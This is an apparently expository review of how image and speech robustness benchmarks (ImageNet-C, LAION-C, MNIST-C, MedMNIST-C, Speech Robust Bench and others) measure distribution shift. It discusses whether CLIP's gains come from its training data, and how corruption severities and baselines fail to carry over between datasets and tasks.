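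Replacing ImageNet-C with a brightness test would be a mistake, though. Taori and colleagues compared more than 40 synthetic measures, so some would score high by chance. The 0.56 for brightness comes from the released image files, and applying the same corruption in memory gave only 0.34. Training on brightness also left ResNet-50 slightly below the line on ImageNetV2, about where the ordinary version was, so brightness robustness may accompany natural robustness without causing it.

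*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* reports a far higher correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, 0.857 across 21 models. It measures robustness as the drop in accuracy, without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. The models range from ResNet-18 to a large network with extra training data, and better models tend to lose less accuracy on both tests, which probably explains much of why the correlation is higher. The higher figure is relevant to choosing among finished models, but it is weak evidence that making a given model more robust to corruptions would help it on ImageNetV2.

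Even on this measure, ImageNet-C's correlation with ImageNet-R was only 0.565. Sets with three corruptions from each of six categories had a correlation of 0.707 with ImageNet-R. Their average correlation over five natural test sets was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, but they predicted results on ImageNetV2 less well than ImageNet-C did.

### DeepAugment and the case for synthetic tests

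Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argue that gains on synthetic tests carry over to real images. They introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures. DeepAugment randomly damages this network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting pictures are distorted but usually still show the same object, and the classifier trains on them alongside the originals.

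An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the gain, because error on photographs of the same classes went from 7.9% to 8.0%. Pretraining on about ten times as much labeled ImageNet data lowered the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8%.

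Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether results on ImageNet-C's simulated blur hold for real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. Ten networks ranked in almost the same order on these photographs as on ImageNet-C's four blurs, but DeepAugment and AugMix helped less on real blur. They lowered ResNet-50's error by 20 points on simulated blur, from 65% to 45%, and by 7 points on real blur, from 58.7% to 51.7%. With only 1,000 photographs, several of the smaller differences between networks could be chance.

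Two other datasets test changes that blur and noise programs do not imitate. The first contains photographs of shop fronts, with training images from North America and test images from France. The second contains pictures of clothing that differ in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. The table shows how much AugMix improved ResNet-50 on ordinary and shifted images.

| Shifted test images | Gain on ordinary images (points) | Gain on shifted images (points) |
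|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Blurry photographs | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| French shop fronts | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Clothing | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The clothing gains are increases in average precision, and the other gains are reductions in error rate.

AugMix gained several times as much on renditions and blurry photographs as on ordinary images, but on shop fronts and clothing it gained little beyond its ordinary improvement. Every network tested still had roughly twice the error on French shop fronts, and DeepAugment made that error slightly worse. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that varied augmentation helps when texture and fine detail change, but not when the buildings themselves look different, and that no method they tested helped everywhere.

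### The same network in both studies

Taori and colleagues wrote that existing methods gave little or no benefit on the natural shifts then available, while Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies mostly used different test sets. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so its textures should be much like ImageNet's, whereas ImageNet-R changes texture on purpose.

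Taori and colleagues later tested the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix and found that its effective robustness was −0.1 points on ImageNetV2 and +10.2 points on ImageNet-R. Across all the non-standard models, corruption robustness correlated weakly with robustness on ImageNet-R, at 0.35. The correlation was 0.76 among models that used robustness methods other than adversarial training.

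The measurements are therefore compatible, but the conclusions on both sides are too broad. Some synthetic gains do reach natural images, contrary to the strongest reading of Taori and colleagues. The results on the shop fronts and ImageNetV2 show that a good ImageNet-C score does not guarantee robustness to other shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the natural shift resembles the synthetic one. These results fit their suggestion, but they did not test it on natural images themselves.

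### Simulated and photographed corruption

Weather allows a closer comparison, because researchers can photograph real snow as well as simulate it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. The team tested them on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

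They scored each model by the overlap between its labeled regions and the correct ones, and correlated the scores across models.

| Simulated corruption | Photographed condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The results are plausibly weak because ImageNet-C's fog does not thicken with distance and its brightness corruption lightens images, whereas night darkens them. The estimates are also imprecise. The study lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, and with 26 independent models, a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.65 could produce the figure for fog.

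Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers need not photograph such conditions. That conclusion goes too far, given their own results for fog and night. They also correlated raw scores, so a model that is generally better at segmentation would do well on both tests. The study supports using simulated corruptions to rank models roughly, but does not show that a method which improves robustness to simulated snow would help in real snow.

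*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger study from the same group, also found a strong correlation for segmentation. It tested 61 object detectors, but only on simulated corruptions. The detectors' scores on flat corruptions correlated highly with their scores on corruptions that account for scene depth, yet most detectors failed almost completely on some of the depth-aware ones, including certain kinds of motion blur. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still badly underestimate how often they will fail.

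Photographing the same picture under controlled conditions avoids comparing different scenes. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with a real camera. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the shutter speed, the aperture and the sensor's sensitivity to light. The resulting 202,000 images form ImageNet-ES. They found that existing digital augmentations did not cover these changes, and that adding camera and lighting variations to the training images improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

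Some settings destroyed the object in the picture, so even images taken with real cameras may no longer match their labels. A screen also gives off its own light, unlike most objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a follow-up set, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the new set uses printed pictures under six lighting conditions and has 192,000 test images. Both sets capture real effects of light and sensors, but neither includes real weather.

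Another approach is to adjust the simulation until it matches photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, does this for rain and snow. For each, it uses two image statistics that distinguish real bad weather from clear conditions, and requires their values at every severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. The paper notes that this checks only appearance, not whether the same models would be most robust in real weather. The street-scene results support this caution, since models ranked in much the same order on simulated and real snow even though the two looked different to a human eye.

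## When the training data already contain the test shift

Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain blurred and noisy images, paintings and sketches, which are rare in ImageNet. Web-scale training sets, which consist of hundreds of millions of lightly filtered images from the internet, contain many of each kind.

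*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports how many training images in two datasets are renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other images with simplified texture. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, or about 5,000 images. In LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, the share is at least 7.9% after removing duplicates, or 16 million images, which is more than ten times the size of ImageNet's entire training set. If a model trained on LAION recognizes sketched dogs, we can't tell from its score alone whether it generalized from photographs or learned from other sketches.

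### CLIP's early gains

This became a practical problem in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP. It was trained on 400 million captioned web images to match each image with its own caption rather than those of other images. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model does not train on the benchmark's labeled examples.

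*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural distribution shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy, while most models trained on ImageNet lost 12.

Much of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 points on ObjectNet.

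OpenAI also looked for copies of test images in the training data. Across 35 test sets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy on a set by more than 0.1 points. But a search for copies would not count the millions of other sketches that a model could learn from.

The same paper gives an example of truly unfamiliar data. CLIP's training set had almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits, and CLIP classified only 88% of them correctly. A logistic regression on the raw pixels did better, although it was trained on MNIST. OpenAI's researchers call it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied training set will make all data in-distribution.

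### Fang and colleagues trace the gains to the data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, its content, the captions used in training, the texts used in testing, and the training loss. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out size in experiments with smaller training sets.

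To test whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on these images with the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line when accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

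They then removed the language from YFCC, a dataset of captioned photographs that does make CLIP models robust. A network first learned from the images alone, then trained on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the test texts in over a hundred ways made no real difference, and neither did using losses similar to CLIP's on ImageNet, which left the content of the training data as the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness.

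*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern across several architectures. CLIP models trained on LAION, YFCC and other web collections were robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while those trained on ImageNet images with captions were not.

The evidence that the content of the training data matters is strong, although the captioned ImageNet models reached only about 32% accuracy on ImageNet, far below OpenAI's. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web data, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity alone. Varied photographs might teach a model features that work on sketches, or the training data might include sketches.

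### Removing the images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these explanations by removing training images and retraining CLIP. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. Accuracy clearly rose with similarity to the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had no similar image in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy.

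About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The researchers removed these and many more. For each test image $t$, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

$$s_t = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x),$$

and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to $t$ was greater than $s_t$. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test than ImageNet's own training images. To make the comparison fair, they also added the ImageNet training images to LAION, for a total of about 201 million.

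| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

Accuracy fell only slightly when the closest matches to the test images were removed from the training data. The CLIP model trained without the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not be the main reason for CLIP's performance.

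They also pointed out that the model could still have learned what sketches look like. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and chairs.

### Removing a whole style

The 2024 study closed that gap by removing renditions altogether. The team labeled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they preserved fine texture. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images accepted for a category belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The classifiers were too uncertain about most LAION images to place them in either dataset.

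The classifiers also showed that after the 2023 study's procedure removed close matches to all six of its test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images (more than 11 million) were still renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, because some sets of renditions contained photographs and vice versa. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

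| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training set contained none, and the relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. LAION-Natural also lacks collages, images of text and other ambiguous pictures, but adding renditions alone was enough to restore the accuracy (last row).

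The two studies are consistent if a model needs to see examples of a style in training, but not every object in that style. Recognizing a sketched dog after seeing sketched cats and photographed dogs is still generalization, but an easier kind than ImageNet-Sketch was designed to test.

The 2024 paper calls the out-of-distribution generalization of web-trained models an "illusion", which overstates its results. LAION-Natural models still recognized some renditions, although a few renditions that slipped past the filter may have helped. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, LAION-Natural models had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's success on renditions but not its success on unusual photographs.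 Web photographs may include more odd angles and cluttered rooms than ImageNet does, but training a classifier to find and remove those photographs is much harder.

### Scores near the ceiling

Whatever the cause, the older test sets have become much easier for the best models. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an image network trained without captions or labels and compared it with other recent networks. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using ImageNet's training images.

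| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 22.7 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, and ResNet-152 scored 29% on ObjectNet in 2019. Perception Encoder's 89.0% on ImageNet-A is close to Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy. ObjectNet has the most room for improvement, since people scored about 95% on a somewhat easier version of the task.

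ImageNet-C leaves less room for improvement than DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 suggests. Given AlexNet's average error of about 79%, DINOv3 gets roughly 15% of the corrupted images wrong, compared with 11.6% of the clean ones. Many of those errors may be due to wrong labels. Based on Volkov and colleagues' count of label errors, even a model that always named a correct object would have an mCE of about 11.

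Many of the corruptions also no longer distinguish strong models from one another. *SwordBench* tested 19 of them on a few object classes and found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across different versions of CLIP.

Exposure may explain part of this, but training on corrupted images does not guarantee robustness to them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally more robust than standard models only on natural shifts. If training on blurred and noisy web pictures were enough, CLIP should also have been more robust to corruptions.

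The strongest models of 2026 still lose accuracy on some tests labeled out-of-distribution. On VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as jigsaw completion and paper folding, *AdaLoop* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.6% in-distribution and 80.6% out-of-distribution for GPT-6 Astra, and 87.6% and 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. Neither model's training data is public, so we can't tell from these labels what was new to the models, and the out-of-distribution set may simply be harder.

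### LAION-C's six distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* as a corruption benchmark that would be new even to web-trained models. When they searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions by name, they easily found similar images from all four families. So they gave up on realism and created six artificial distortions, each with five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest to strongest setting |
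|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average color | Tile size 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | Moves random rectangles sideways and separates the color channels | 4 to 20 rectangles |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, near-vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
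| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | Brightness change of 50 to as much as 255 |

The images come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues combined 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test as the models. They removed images that showed objects from two of the broad classes and kept 273 per class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gave 131,040 images. They set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing.

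To check that LAION-C was less familiar than ImageNet-C, they measured the distance of each from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those features in two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

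The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore less like LAION as a whole, but LAION may still contain similar images, since people post photo mosaics and glitch art online. A few thousand such images among hundreds of millions would hardly change the distance, and Mintun and colleagues found that a network can learn from rare examples.

Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C is less familiar to the models because it is harder for them. This is weaker evidence, because a distortion can be hard without being new. For example, the stickers in LAION-C cover about 66% of the object at the mildest setting and 92% at the strongest.

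### What 58 models scored

The LAION-C paper reports results for 58 image models, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the images. Scores clustered near the top of the scale on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. For nine models trained on LAION, the paper reports a standard deviation in scores of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other out-of-distribution test sets.

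That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Four LAION-trained models in the main results have overall scores between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The figure of 27 most likely includes differences between the five levels as well as between models, and most of the other test sets have no levels. The two benchmarks also put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.66 across 40 models).

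The scores might be low only because the distortions had made the objects unrecognizable. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-trained large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
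| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. Images with the strongest mosaics or stickers may not contain enough, and the model classified only 47.7% of the strongest mosaics correctly even after this training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the information is in the object or the background. A patch of visible water makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess even if stickers hide the object completely.

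### People against models

For the human comparison, 19 students sat in a dark booth and classified 600 images each, for a total of 11,400 answers. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, followed by 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that nobody could learn the test ones in advance. The students earned €12 an hour plus small bonuses and took about an hour each, so the answers probably cost only a few hundred euros.

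| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and were far ahead on the others. Overall, the top model, a version of EVA, scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran et al., 2026) found that models of this kind were well behind specialist vision models on standard tasks.

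Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% for the "best person" averages the top scores of different people. People were also under a time limit and might do better with a longer look. But these details are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points on geometric shapes.

Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

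$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model each get 60% of images right, $p_e$ is 0.52. If $p_o$ is 0.66, $\kappa$ is then 0.29. In the experiment, $\kappa$ stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues suggest that the models use cues that people don't, probably including what remains of the background.

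Recognizing an object in a distorted image is also a different skill from identifying the distortion. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models with multiple-choice questions about the type and severity of distortions. The best model scored 61.9%, about the same as the average person (60.2%) and below the majority vote of several people (65.7%).

### The price of strangeness

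LAION-C's distortions are novel because they don't resemble what models encounter in ordinary use. A delivery robot, for example, will encounter rain and dirty lenses but not photographs made of other photographs. Li and colleagues treat the distortions as a stand-in for surprises nobody can predict, which makes sense only if robustness to one strange distortion carries over to others.

A distortion can be missing from the training images but still resemble something in the training method. Stickers and geometric shapes both hide most of the object, yet the larger BEiT-v2 model scored 43.8% on stickers and 11.8% on shapes. It was trained to predict hidden patches of an image, which may have prepared it for small square stickers. EVA was trained in a similar way but did well on both.

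The alternative is to keep a realistic test and control the training data, as the LAION-Natural study did. This measures generalization more cleanly but requires training a new model each time, which took several days on four or eight GPUs even for a small version of CLIP. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model whose training data is secret, but they can run LAION-C on any model that accepts images.

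LAION-C's distortions will probably become familiar to later models. The images are public, and training on the distortions raised one model's average score from about 57% to 88%. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark except for analysis, but a developer who gathers images from the web may train on it without knowing.

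## Why a benchmark does not move freely to another dataset or task

LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, tests whether a model can recognize the object in an ImageNet photograph. People who build tumor detectors or speech recognizers need a test on their own kind of data, and the easiest way to get one is to adapt an existing design. ImageNet-C's corruption programs run on almost any image with little change, but the judgments behind them do not transfer to new data. Anyone who reuses the programs has to check again that the labels are still correct after corruption, that the severity levels suit the new images, that the corruptions could occur where the model will be used, and that the score is compared with a suitable baseline.

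### Smaller pictures need other strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made CIFAR-10-C, a version of their benchmark for CIFAR-10's photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise ranges from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C, but from 0.04 to 0.10 in their code for CIFAR-10-C. Noise of 0.38 would be a far harder test in the smaller pictures, because each of their pixels covers as much of the scene as a block of 7 by 7 pixels in a 224-pixel picture. Averaging independent noise over those 49 pixels divides its standard deviation by 7, so ImageNet-C's strongest noise obscures large shapes about as much as noise of 0.05 would in a CIFAR-10 picture.

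Severity levels can also become too mild when the images are larger. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred photographs with a standard deviation of 2 pixels and called this roughly severity 2 on ImageNet-C's scale. Many of the photographs were about 640 pixels wide, and at that width the blur covers only a third as much of the scene as it would at 224 pixels. Each of the two models lost 3 percentage points of accuracy.

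### A new list for handwritten digits

MNIST, a set of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, needed different corruptions from ImageNet-C, as well as different strengths. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, each at a single strength. They adapted seven, including fog and motion blur, from ImageNet-C's code. The other eight include sliding or rotating the digit, drawing a zigzag across it and keeping only its outline.

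The digit benchmark avoids corruptions on which models failed in much the same way. Its corruption strengths were set, and checked by eye, so that networks made mistakes but people could still read the digits. Digits need this check more than photographs do, because turning an image upside down can change a 6 into a 9 but doesn't stop a dog from being a dog.

An ordinary network classified 99.2% of the clean MNIST digits correctly and about 91% of the corrupted ones. More than half of its errors came from two corruptions. Its accuracy was 56.3% on digits shifted horizontally or vertically and 67.2% on digits reduced to outlines. MNIST's digits are all centered, so a network trained on them was not trained on off-center ones. ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, which vary an object's position, so shifting is a much weaker test for them.

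Findings about training methods did not carry over either. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, had improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on MNIST-C as a normally trained one. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, and earlier researchers had found that one of these three networks resisted attacks by rounding pixels at a threshold of about 0.5. A small attack rarely pushes a pixel across that threshold, but brightening the whole picture does. On brightened digits, that network got 45% right, while the normally trained one got 97%.

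The score's reference network also caused a problem. Mu and Gilmer used the ordinary network as the reference instead of AlexNet, so a model's relative corruption error is its drop in accuracy divided by the ordinary network's drop. For brightness, the ordinary network's drop is only 1.9 points. One adversarially trained network dropped 67.9 points on brightness, or 36 times as much. Its average accuracy was 81.1% and its relative mCE was 497, while another model with 82.5% accuracy had a relative mCE of 234. Brightness alone accounts for nearly 90% of the difference in relative mCE.

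### Boxes around objects

An object detector must name each object and draw a box around it. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, rewrote ImageNet-C's 15 corruption programs to accept images of any size and ran them on three detection datasets. Most of these corruptions leave objects where they were, so the original boxes still fit. MNIST-C's shifts and rotations would leave the names correct but the boxes in the wrong place, unless the program moved the boxes too.

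AlexNet does not draw boxes, so Michaelis and colleagues dropped it as a reference. They measure performance $P$ by average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalizes false alarms, and average it over the corruptions and severities:

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The benchmark ranks detectors by mean performance under corruption (mPC) and also reports rPC, the share of clean performance that remains. These results are for Faster R-CNN, a common detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

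| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Share kept (rPC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |

The corruptions and nominal severities are the same in all three rows. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes has many small objects, and a corruption that barely affects a large bus may hide a distant pedestrian. The scoring also differs, because a box counts as correct on PASCAL VOC if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%, while scores on the other two datasets are averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. A slightly misplaced box can therefore count in full on PASCAL VOC and lose credit on COCO. COCO and Cityscapes use the same measure, so the gap between them is better evidence that the images matter.

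### Medical images

Some corruptions found in ordinary photographs, such as snow, do not occur in X-rays, and microscope slides can have faults that photographs do not. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) therefore uses published accounts of imaging faults to choose separate corruptions for 12 medical datasets made with nine imaging methods. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. The table shows some of the other corruptions.

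| Images | Added corruptions |
|---|---|
| Tissue and blood cells under a microscope | Stain deposits, air bubbles, poor focus, color changes |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans | Four kinds of noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast |
| Skin lesions | Noise, blur, black corners from the instrument, characters printed by the camera |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, brightness changes, low contrast |

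They also set the corruption strengths separately for each dataset. It is harder to judge whether a corruption preserves the label in medical scans than in ordinary photographs, because anyone can recognize a dog in a blurred photograph, but it takes a specialist to tell whether a blurred scan still shows a small tumor.

Medical datasets often have many more examples of some classes than others. If 95% of patients are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" is 95% accurate. Di Salvo and colleagues therefore use balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes and would give this model an error of 50%. They then divide by AlexNet's error, as ImageNet-C does, but they use its balanced error and retrain AlexNet on each medical dataset.

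| Network | Clean balanced accuracy (%) | Corrupted balanced accuracy (%) | Error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 |
| VGG-16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 |

ResNet-50 scores 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 131.5 on MedMNIST-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter, since some of the medical datasets have fewer than 1,000 training images. Both benchmarks also set AlexNet's score at 100, but AlexNet trails ResNet-50 by about 20 points on clean ImageNet pictures and leads it by three on these medical datasets. A score of 90 on MedMNIST-C is therefore measured against a much stronger baseline than a score of 90 on ImageNet-C.

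The ban on training with the test corruptions matters as much on a new dataset as on the original. Di Salvo and colleagues also offer their corruptions for use in training. Training a ResNet-18 on all of them raised its average AUC, a measure of how well a model separates the classes, by 9.2 points on the corrupted images. When they left out the category of corruption being tested, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from a general-purpose augmentation method. Mu and Gilmer found a larger difference with their 31 corruptions. Training on all of them raised accuracy from 90.4% to 98.0%, but leaving out the tested one raised it only to 91.7%.

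### Speech

Speech recognition needs its own corruptions, error measure and reference. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies 114 perturbations to recorded speech, such as street noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and adversarial attacks. It also includes real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, which would be hard to simulate.

The speech benchmark uses the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For each scenario, it subtracts the rate on clean speech from the scenario's rate. To average over easy and hard scenarios, it divides this increase by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell. The estimate comes from two programs, PESQ and DNSMOS, that predict how people would rate a recording.

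This reference doesn't depend on the quirks of one old model, but it can still give a single scenario too much weight. On accented Spanish, the word error rate of a model called Canary rose by 205 points. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.) Dividing by the quality estimate turned this rise into a score of 700, which brought Canary's average over seven kinds of scenario to 120, compared with about 24 without accents.

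For accents and social gatherings, the clean rate comes from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings whose speakers and words are different from those in the real recordings being tested. The calculated rise therefore reflects both the shift and any difference in how hard the sentences are.

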